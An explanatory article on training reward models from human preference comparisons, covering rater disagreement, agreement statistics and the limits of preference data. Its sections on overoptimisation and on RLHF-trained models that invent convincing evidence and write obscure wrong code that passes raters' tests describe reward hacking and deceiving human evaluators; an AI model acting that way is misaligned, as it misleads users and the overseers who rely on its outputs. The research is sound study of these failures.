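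A predicted preference of 73% for A can describe two different groups of raters. In one, every rater is unsure and would choose A about 73 times out of 100. In the other, 73% of raters firmly prefer A and 27% firmly prefer B, as might happen if most raters were patients and the rest were cardiologists. Both groups produce the same share of votes for A, so the reward model learns the same gap of 1 between the rewards for A and B.

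If every rater wavers, the drafts are probably close in quality, and giving everyone A does little harm. If the raters are firmly split, giving everyone A leaves more than a quarter of them with the draft they like less, and it would be better to find out who is reading. A developer can tell these cases apart only with extra information, such as repeated ratings from the same person or a record of whose preference each label expresses.

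The scores also have no fixed zero. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the gap between them, so the prediction stays the same. Since raters compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt's scores can shift by a different constant without affecting the fit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore shifts each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averages zero before comparing the models. A positive score then means that a response scored above that policy's average, but the response may still be poor.

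Comparisons alone give no score below which a summary is unacceptable. This doesn't matter for the GRPO update, which subtracts the group's mean, but it matters when a developer wants to withhold bad summaries. If all four drafts exaggerate the benefit of the drug, one of them still wins every comparison and gets the highest score, so the highest score doesn't show that a summary is correct or good enough.

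### Why unlimited comparisons can fall short

More ratings would reduce the noise in these scores, but Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, argue that even unlimited perfect comparisons can fail to identify a nearly optimal policy. They treat a pretrained model as having a fixed set of strategies for answering, so later training only changes which strategy it uses for each query. There are far more possible queries than strategies or internal representations, so the model has to treat many different queries alike.

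They compare this to an election in which the queries are the voters and the strategies are the candidates. For each query, the strategies rank by how well they answer it, and training has to choose one strategy for all the queries that the model can't tell apart. The table shows a case with three such queries, using values that fit one of their examples.

| Strategy | Value on query 1 | Value on query 2 | Value on query 3 | Total |
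|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

C has the highest total, although it comes second on every query. Earlier research showed that standard training on preferences is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. With three candidates, this rule gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a last. A gets 4 points, C gets 3 and B gets 2, so training selects A rather than C.

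No algorithm can solve this problem from comparisons alone, however many it receives. If C were worth only 0.1 on each query, it would still come second every time, so every comparison would have the same result. But its total would be 0.3, and A would be the best choice by far.

Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that, for any pretrained model and any method that learns only from noiseless comparisons, there is some objective on which the best achievable model beats the trained one by a large factor. The guaranteed factor grows with the square root of the number of strategies, so quadrupling the number of strategies doubles it. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often developers have such an objective. The proof assumes that each response has a numerical value and that later training creates no new strategies.

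Earlier work had shown that noisy comparisons can be enough if raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula above, because the share of votes then shows how large a difference is. Zhao and colleagues reply that developers can't verify this assumption, and a group of firmly divided raters would violate it. The conclusion also depends on the exact formula. Suppose a rater prefers A with probability $u_A/(u_A + u_B)$, where $u$ is the value of a response. Values of 0.9 and 0.3 then give 75%, but so do 0.09 and 0.03. The votes show the ratio between the two values but not their size, and the total over all queries depends on their size. With this formula, the guaranteed factor grows in proportion to the number of strategies.

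They expect reasoning to suffer more than instruction-following because many useful reasoning habits resemble strategy C. A model that backtracks, rechecking and revising its steps, writes longer answers to problems it would have solved anyway, but it can also correct a wrong first attempt. Backtracking may therefore lose most single comparisons and still be the best general habit. By contrast, when a prompt asks for a list of three items, the response that follows the instruction will usually win on that prompt.

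Zhao and colleagues tested whether raters penalise backtracking, using 50 mathematics and reasoning questions. For each question, they had Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro choose between two correct answers, one that backtracked and one that didn't. It chose the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases, including when it followed the labelling instructions of Ouyang and colleagues. This is limited evidence about people, because a language model stood in for the raters. Both answers were also always correct, so the test left out cases in which backtracking improves the answer. And raters who see only the final answer can't penalise the reasoning behind it.

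A few absolute scores would help a lot. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that keeps the loss within a constant factor, and the number of absolute scores it needs grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. Raters could, for example, flag very poor responses or state how strong a preference is. The five-point scale already records the strength of a preference, but developers discard it when they reduce the rating to a binary label.

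### Pushing a reward model too far

Even when comparisons contain enough information, a reward model learns from a limited number of them, so its scores are most reliable for responses similar to those in its training data. Training the policy then moves it towards whatever scores highest, including responses the reward model overrates. Past some point, responses get worse as their scores rise. Researchers call this overoptimisation, a form of reward hacking.

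Gao and colleagues measured the effect in 2022. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have been expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels. They then optimised responses against each proxy and recorded both scores. As the proxy score rose, the gold score first rose and later fell.

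Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the gold score followed this curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

The constant $a$ describes the initial gain, and $b$ describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.25, the gold score peaks at a gain of 1 when $d$ is 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses. When $d$ reaches 4, the gain is back to zero. For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve uses $\log d$ instead of $d$ inside the brackets.

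Ordinary noise in the proxy score doesn't explain why the gold score fell. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, the gold score would keep rising, half as fast as the proxy score. The proxies must therefore have had other errors, perhaps because they rewarded features that were correlated with quality only in ordinary responses.

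Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the gold scores. In these experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early, because the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy was no higher with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The same problem occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall for methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting for response length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

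Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the number of comparisons affects the peak. Aouad and colleagues propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

A policy allowed to move a distance of $K$ can do roughly as well as picking the best of $e^K$ responses, but $M$ comparisons give information about at most $2M$ responses. If response quality follows a bell curve, the best of $n$ responses lies about $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ standard deviations above the average. The smaller of $e^K$ and $2M$ determines the gain. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, moving the policy further can't be expected to help and may do harm.

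To test the rule, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ sampling reached. With the smallest proxies, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. A plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0%, although the square root fit better for the larger proxies. Returns diminish quickly under either curve. Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

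The rule still fitted well when simulated rater noise changed a third of the labels. But the experiments involved no people, and they selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy instead of training a new one. The theory proves that no policy can beat this rate of growth. It also proves that a policy can match the rate up to a constant factor, given well-chosen comparisons and a suitable proxy. This explains a plateau but not the decline that Gao and colleagues saw.

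### When wrong answers persuade raters

The gold models in these experiments could not misjudge an answer, because their scores defined what was good, but human raters can be wrong about whether an answer is correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), tested whether training on a stand-in for human approval makes this problem worse. They trained models with seven billion parameters on a reading task and a programming task. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice.

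The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. Training hardly changed how often the models were correct, but the raters approved of their output more often. The last two columns of the table show how often raters accepted wrong output on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

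| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong output accepted before training | Wrong output accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The raters put in at least as much effort with the trained models. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes in both conditions, but the trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. On the programming task, incorrect programs became harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote.

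The reward for the programming result came from the two simplest unit tests for each problem, so the result isn't evidence about learned preferences. Wen and colleagues chose these tests to imitate their raters, who wrote 2.4 simple tests per program on average. This setting is closer to the leaky test suites Zhang studied.

The reading result has a more serious weakness. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the passages had been cut so short during training that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received no passage, so it could only score how good an argument sounded. The policy therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly.

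Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, giving it and the policy the full passages. They also used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and no longer fell as the reward rose. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it again didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the original model learned so little, while the drop in accuracy may also have depended on the older model or its prompts.

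Wen and colleagues argue that the limited information is realistic, since raters often lack the time to read a long source. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings, without human raters. The finding that these models fooled these raters still stands, but it comes from training in which the reward model wasn't given the source, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary preference training misleads people.

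Other evidence suggests that the concern isn't limited to that experiment. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On a benchmark called Marketplace, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language measured, including unverified claims and true but deceptive statements. Satisfaction and misleading language rose together, although this isn't the same as making people accept wrong answers.

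Like the reward model that never received the passage, one that receives the draft medical summary without the trial's tables can learn what a well-supported claim sounds like, but it can't check whether the trial supports the summary's claims.

### Where no answer is correct

These objections are much weaker when the goal is itself a preference. If a summary is supposed to be clear to patients, a patient's choice between two drafts is direct evidence of clarity, whereas a program could only measure a substitute such as sentence length. Lambert points out that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, for both people and models. Despite their impossibility result, Zhao and colleagues also say that comparisons are cheap to collect at scale and reward subtle improvements in quality.

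Training on patients' comparisons of clarity can still over-optimize a policy, and a clear majority can still hide a minority who firmly disagree. But if the score stands only for clarity, a patient who finds draft A clearer isn't making a factual mistake that the policy could learn to exploit. A developer can keep the score limited to clarity by checking the figures first and asking patients to compare only drafts that pass. If patients can also mark both drafts as unclear, their ratings give some information about whether the drafts are clear, not just which one is clearer.

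## What a rater's judgement stands for

Raters say which draft they find clearer, but they also answer questions that aren't about themselves, such as whether a response is accurate, offensive or harmful. If a developer disagrees with a rater on such a question, whether to overrule her depends on why the developer asked. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can have: extension, evidence and authority.

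In extension, raters stand in for the system's designers, who don't have time to judge thousands of responses themselves. A rater tries to give the answer the designers would have given. Designers who disagree with a label can change it, because the label was only a guess at their view.

When a rater's judgement serves as evidence, the rater tells the designers something they don't already know. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or a community's opinion, such as whether people in some country find a joke offensive. A designer who disagrees with the rater therefore has a reason to reconsider.

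When raters have authority, the decision is theirs, and their answer counts because of who they are, much as a citizen's vote counts whether or not she is well informed. Coyne doesn't think a lone crowdworker has this authority, but a group of raters can acquire it if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to accept their decisions. He compares such a group to a "mini-legislature".

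### Is this response harmful?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to stop taking an antidepressant without seeing a doctor, and the chatbot explains how. Raters then have to judge whether the response is harmful. The table applies Coyne's recommendations to this case.

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who tend to judge as the designers do | Does this break the company's policy on medical advice? | Designers' own labels, or agreement between raters | Majority verdict |
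| Evidence about a fact | Psychiatrists and pharmacists | From what you know, could a patient who follows this come to harm? | Agreement between raters | Majority verdict |
| Evidence about a community's view | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people here consider this harmful? | Neither designers' labels nor agreement | The share who say yes |
| Authority | A random, representative sample of the public | Should the chatbot be able to give this answer? | Neither designers' labels nor agreement | A fair voting rule, with majority rule as the usual starting point |

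The four questions can have different answers. Pharmacists may find the instructions safe, while most of the public would still want the chatbot to send the user to a doctor. A rater who sees only the word "harmful" has to guess which question to answer.

Condorcet's jury theorem explains why majority verdicts suit factual questions. If five pharmacists are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 84% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 32% of the time, so extra votes don't make up for a lack of knowledge. If three of the five call the response dangerous, that 60% share doesn't measure how dangerous it is, but when the question is what a community thinks, the share who hold a view is what the developer wants to know.

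### Where agreement is the wrong test

Under both extension and factual evidence, each question has one correct answer, set by the designers' view in the first case and by the facts in the second. Raters who are right will agree, so if raters disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is therefore a reason to trust the labels, although raters can also share a mistake.

A community may not share a single view. Suppose 60% of the public consider the response harmful and 40% don't. A representative sample of 100 people then splits 60 to 40, and two raters picked at random agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), barely more than the 50% expected from coin tosses. If a developer mistakes this disagreement for poor work and drops the 40 dissenters, the remaining raters all agree, but the estimated share of the public who consider the response harmful rises from 60% to 100%.

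Removing raters for disagreeing with the majority, or with the designers, does a different kind of damage when the raters' authority comes only from representing the public. The raters who remain no longer represent the public, so they lose their authority to decide.

### When a developer mixes the roles

Authority and extension contradict each other. Raters can't decide on the public's behalf if the developer picks people who agree with its staff and overrules them when they disagree. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because matching the designers' opinion is a different goal from getting the facts right. They are compatible if the designers only want the system to get the facts right, but then the developer should hire pharmacists, not people who think like the designers. Authority and evidence are the most compatible pair. Coyne borrows a comparison from the philosopher David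 Estlund, who points out that people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to reach the truth and because jurors are chosen at random.

Coyne finds mild conflicts of this kind in well-known projects. Ouyang and colleagues were aligning their model to their own preferences and tended to turn down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time, which treats raters as an extension of the researchers. But they also asked applicants how well they could identify sensitive speech about different groups, which is a qualification for giving evidence. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't select them for agreement, but they discussed hard cases with the workers in a chat channel, which mixed the researchers' judgements into the answers.

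Vague instructions can unintentionally mix the roles. If raters hear only that outputs should be helpful, truthful and harmless, some will judge on behalf of the company, some on behalf of their community and some for themselves, and the reward model learns from the mixture. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why raters often agree so little, though he doesn't test the idea.

Mixed roles can also mislead the public. A company may claim that independent raters set its standards when it selected and corrected those raters. Some of the blame for harmful outputs then seems to fall on raters who had little influence over those standards.

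### Splitting the question

Coyne advises developers to split broad qualities such as harmlessness into narrower ones and to collect ratings for each separately, with its own raters, instructions and way of combining answers. The right role for raters depends on what settles the question. Whether a drug dose is correct is a matter of fact, so the developer needs evidence from people who know, but a community's attitudes determine whether repeating the swear words in a popular song is offensive, so there the developer needs evidence about those attitudes.

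Sometimes the choice is between extension and authority. Coyne favours extension for a chatbot's tone, because the company owns the product and nobody else has a claim to decide. He favours authority for whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer, because declining is a political choice that affects everyone, even though the winner is a matter of fact.

Separate ratings cost more, and somebody still has to decide how much each one counts when a response is accurate but offensive. Coyne replies that a single overall rating also contains a hidden weighting, and that developers can also ask who should set the weights. His case is mostly conceptual. He cites one study in which ratings of separate aspects worked better than overall ratings, but the study did not test giving each aspect to a different group of raters.

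### Whether there is a preference to record

All three roles depend on a rater's answer expressing a view she holds. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of research into surveys and decisions to argue that it often does not.

A non-attitude, at one extreme, is an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to the same policy question at different times were almost uncorrelated. A person puts together a constructed preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, which is why people choose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" than when told of a "10% mortality rate". A genuine preference, at the other extreme, stays much the same over time and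 across wordings and predicts what the person does, although some genuine preferences are still forming and vary more.

Ghafouri and colleagues also describe measurement artefacts, which come from the rating task itself. A rater may not have read the response, or two raters may understand "helpful" differently, one as informative and the other as comforting. Asking each rater the same question twice won't reveal this difference in understanding, because both can answer consistently.

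Developers should leave out ratings that reflect non-attitudes, word questions more carefully where people construct their answers, and fix the task where it causes artefacts. Collecting more ratings of the same kind doesn't help if the raters have no opinion to average.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for direct evidence in PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings by people from 75 countries. They found 44 cases in which one person had scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference still forming.

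Raters did give inconsistent scores, but the labels for those inconsistencies are interpretations. Ghafouri and colleagues assigned them partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about such content, so it isn't surprising that they labelled all 18 cases with greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. PRISM raters also score turns within longer conversations, and the same exchange may deserve different scores in different conversations. The analysis covered only inconsistent ratings, so it can't show how common non-attitudes are overall.

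### Similar prompts that may really differ

A second test used ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find prompts with similar meanings. They found seven pairs, with 673 cases in which one person had rated both prompts in a pair. The two scores were at least 15 points apart in 240 of these cases (36%).

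That figure overstates the inconsistency, because Ghafouri and colleagues expected different scores for four of the seven pairs. In one of those pairs, the first prompt asks how a school records grades and the second asks what personal details it holds on its pupils, so a rater who scores the second higher is responding to a real difference. The three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent are better evidence of inconsistency.

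| Subject of the pair | Average score, first prompt | Average score, second prompt | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Raising a reactor's power despite its safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Even these pairs may not be fully equivalent. One reactor prompt asks how to override controls and ignore alarms, which sounds like sabotage. The other also involves disabling the automatic shutdown, but its stated aim is maximum power output. The averages differ by 15 points, so the change affected many raters in the same direction, whether they reacted to the wording alone or saw a real difference in intent. One of the app prompts includes the phrase "without exploiting them", while the other asks for "detailed steps". Ghafouri and colleagues treated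 a stated wish to avoid harm as a reason for a lower score in a different pair, and by that standard the app prompts differ too.

A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, a limitation the paper acknowledges. Small differences in meaning between paired prompts still can't easily explain the most extreme case, in which a rater gave one reactor prompt 100 and the other 0. But some of the large gaps may be slips or ordinary variation, and only repeated ratings of identical prompts could show how many. A follow-up survey with 15 participants and two pairs was too small to settle this.

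### What the consistency filter removed

The paper's most striking result is that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This filter didn't use the similar pairs. It used the spread of a rater's scores within a theme, such as privacy or child harm:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of equally many of her scores, drawn at random}}$$

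Ghafouri and colleagues read a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. But a wide spread can also come from careful judgement. Suppose a theme's five prompts range from harmless to dangerous. One rater scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and another scores them 80, 80, 85, 90 and 90. The variances are 800 and 20. If five random scores from either rater have an expected variance of 800, the first rater's ratio is 1 and the second's is 0.025. The filter would favour the second rater, although the first distinguished the prompts better.

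This concern is realistic because Li and colleagues designed their prompts to range from benign to clearly harmful. It may also help explain why the more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average, because someone who considers everything on a dangerous theme to be dangerous will have both a low ratio and a high average.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took their majority verdict, with 50 as the threshold for harm. Compared with draws from all raters, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The first count is 11.3% of the 150 prompts and the two counts add up to 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine both comparisons.

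Some verdicts would change whichever half of the raters was kept. Li and colleagues aimed to take 64% of their prompts from the middle three of eleven harm levels, where a few votes can easily tip a majority. Comparing the filtered half with random halves would show how many changes are due to the filter itself. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. The filter also has a drawback if the ratings are supposed to represent a community's view, because it keeps only the stricter half of the people sampled.

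Another result suggests that many of these ratings reflect something stable. Li and colleagues found that AI safety models predicted harm ratings better when adapted to the individual rater, which wouldn't happen if people answered at random. Part of this improvement may come from how people habitually use the scale, since some give higher numbers than others.

### Several acceptable answers, one target

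Even stable views can get lost when a developer combines them. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, so people can defend either year. If more raters favour 1957 and the developer keeps only the majority answer, training treats 1963 like any wrong answer.

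Chua and colleagues showed 20 Malaysians prompts about local culture, language and policy, each with three AI-written responses. Three participants judged each prompt's responses and could accept as many as they liked. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by a majority. On a prompt about the use of Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted a pragmatic answer, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between the national language and business custom. A rule that keeps only the most accepted response would discard the second answer, even though a majority accepted it.

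Participants accepted 625 of 963 responses, or 65%. If each verdict were independent and had a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have two or more responses accepted by a majority, which is close to the 79% observed. The result therefore shows that participants accepted answers readily, not that each accepted answer reflects a distinct cultural view. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of distinct views, but Chua and colleagues present only a few examples.

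Picking one winner per prompt also exaggerated the differences between responses. The response in position A won 57 prompts, B won 36 and C won 14, although a majority of raters accepted A for 79 prompts, B for 80 and C for 73. Part of A's lead may come from tie-breaking, because 44 prompts had no unique winner.

Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model, which would score every response rather than delete the runner-up. But a "rejected" label doesn't show whether the losing response was also acceptable, and GRPO makes responses that score below their group's average less likely even when the whole group is acceptable. Giving every acceptable response the same reward would avoid this.

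## Measuring whether raters agree, and what agreement shows

When a question has one right answer, developers usually have several people judge the same responses and count how often they agree. (Agreement is the wrong test when the aim is to learn what a divided public thinks.) The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of responses that two raters label the same way. With more than two raters, researchers average this share over all pairs of raters.

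Suppose that doctors A and B each mark 100 medical summaries as safe or unsafe for patients.

| | B: safe | B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: safe | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| A: unsafe | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

They agree on 92% of the summaries. But each doctor calls 94% of them safe, so even if both handed out their labels at random in those proportions, they would agree 0.94² + 0.06² = 88.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

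$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.920 - 0.887}{1 - 0.887} = 0.29$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It is low here because the doctors rarely agree about which summaries are unsafe. Of the ten summaries that at least one doctor marked unsafe, both doctors marked only two. If they had agreed on 46 safe and 46 unsafe summaries and disagreed on the other eight, with each doctor marking four of those unsafe, agreement would still be 92%, but kappa would be 0.84. Kappa depends on the mix of responses as well as on the raters, so it is hard to interpret without the raw counts.

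Real data can be even more lopsided. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for when a model should use what it remembers about a user, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs of test situations and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was exactly zero. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) had four language models judge whether the retrieved sources supported a legal answer. The models agreed 84.3% of the time, but 86% of their labels were "fully supported". Those two figures imply a Fleiss' kappa, the version for more than two raters, of only about 0.35 to 0.4.

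Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement observed, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of raters and missing ratings, and it can treat ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. It is negative when raters disagree more than chance would predict. By convention, 0.80 is good and 0.67 is the lowest acceptable value.

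The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is for numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between responses}}{\text{variance between responses} + \text{variance between raters} + \text{remaining variance}}$$

This version of the ICC counts a difference in strictness as disagreement. If one doctor scores three drafts 5, 4 and 3 and another scores them 4, 3 and 2, they rank the drafts identically, but the ICC is 0.67 and their percentage agreement is zero.

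### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose a yes-or-no question has a right answer, and two raters each get it right with probability $p$, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

If two raters agree 73% of the time, each is right with probability $p$ of about 84%. A majority of three such raters is right with probability $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$, or 93%. So raters whose agreement looks mediocre can still produce good labels by majority vote, as long as their errors are independent.

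The equation has a second solution, in which raters are right only 16% of the time but still agree 73% of the time because they usually give the same wrong answer. A developer can't distinguish the two cases from agreement alone, and so has to assume that the raters do better than chance or compare some of their answers with reference labels.

Now suppose that 10% of the questions involve a misconception that every rater shares, so they all give the same wrong answer. Because the raters always agree on these questions, they need to be right only 82% of the time on the others to reach 73% agreement overall.

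| | Independent errors only | Shared error on 10% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree | 73% | 73% |
| One rater is right | 84% | 73% |
| A majority of three is right | 93% | 82% |
| A majority of very many is right | Nearly 100% | 90% |

The agreement rate is the same in both columns, and no number of extra votes removes the shared error.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors among nine language models from seven developers. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority label of 100 people as the right answer for each of 1,000 items and computed how strongly the models' errors correlated. The average correlation was 0.391. A formula from the statistician Leslie Kish converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

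$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation. Even with an unlimited number of such judges, the result can't rise above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items. The best single model was right on 71.8%, and the predicted figure for independent judges was 94%. On the 319 items where all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of such items.

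Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors more alike, lowering the number of effective votes to 1.94. Kohli also estimated that people supply roughly twice as many effective votes as the models. That comparison is rough because it draws ten labels per item from the pool of 100 instead of following the same ten people, so it misses habits that a person carries from item to item. The experiment also can't detect a mistake that most people make, because the human majority defines the right answer.

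### How often raters agree in practice

*TaP* (2025) reports that raters typically agreed on 60–75% of comparisons in the early preference-training work that Ouyang and colleagues and a team at Anthropic published in 2022, and in later work. Agreement hasn't risen much since 2022. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428. Kappa was highest for law and regulation, at 0.503, and lowest for the arts, at 0.348.

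A model trained on these labels could score higher than 71.4%, the rate at which two experts agree, although the paper treats that rate as a practical upper limit. If each pair has a right answer and the experts make independent errors, 71.4% agreement implies that each expert is right about 83% of the time. A model that always found the right answer would then match one expert about 83% of the time and the majority of three experts about 92% of the time. If the pairs have no right answer, a model could still match the majority's preference more often than one expert matches another's.

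In *TaP*, which generates preference data automatically, human raters agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples, and language models agreed with each other on more than 90%. Kohli's results are a reason to doubt that the models' higher agreement means higher accuracy.

People also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat their comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases. The figure was 73.9% for choices they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% for "slightly better". The researchers then tested their models only on the strong preferences. The percentages work out to 34 of 46 and 17 of 29, so the difference could easily be chance. The low overall figure is more informative because these raters were choosing the answer they themselves would like to receive, so a different rater's taste can't explain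 why their choices changed.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Jafari, Rust and colleagues tested whether experts agree more closely when safety is at stake (*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, 2026). They wrote prompts about depression, psychosis, addiction and other conditions, varying how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. Four language models answered 90 prompts each. Three certified psychiatrists scored all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written each one. Before scoring, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going through the scales and practising on other examples.

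| Factor | ICC of one rater | ICC of the average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
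| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

An ICC below 0.40 is poor by the usual guidelines, and the single-rater ICC for every factor was below that. The ICC pooled over all factors was 0.269, so differences between the responses explained only about 27% of the variation in scores.

The abstract says that raters disagreed most on suicide and self-harm, but another category ranked marginally higher in the study's results. The mean absolute deviation, which measures how far apart the scores were, was 0.602 points for responses that might reinforce hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm. It was lowest for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), at 0.461. The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale. Seven of the ten responses with the most disagreement concerned suicide or self-harm,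 although these made up only a fifth of the data, so the extreme cases support the abstract better.

Jafari and colleagues then interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Expert A first asked whether a response could hurt someone and was satisfied if it couldn't. Expert B worried that a safe but cold answer would make the user close the chat and not try again. Expert C stressed cultural context and rated a response highly for boundaries only if it explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Few responses did, so C gave 332 of the 360 a 2 for boundaries. Expert A thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

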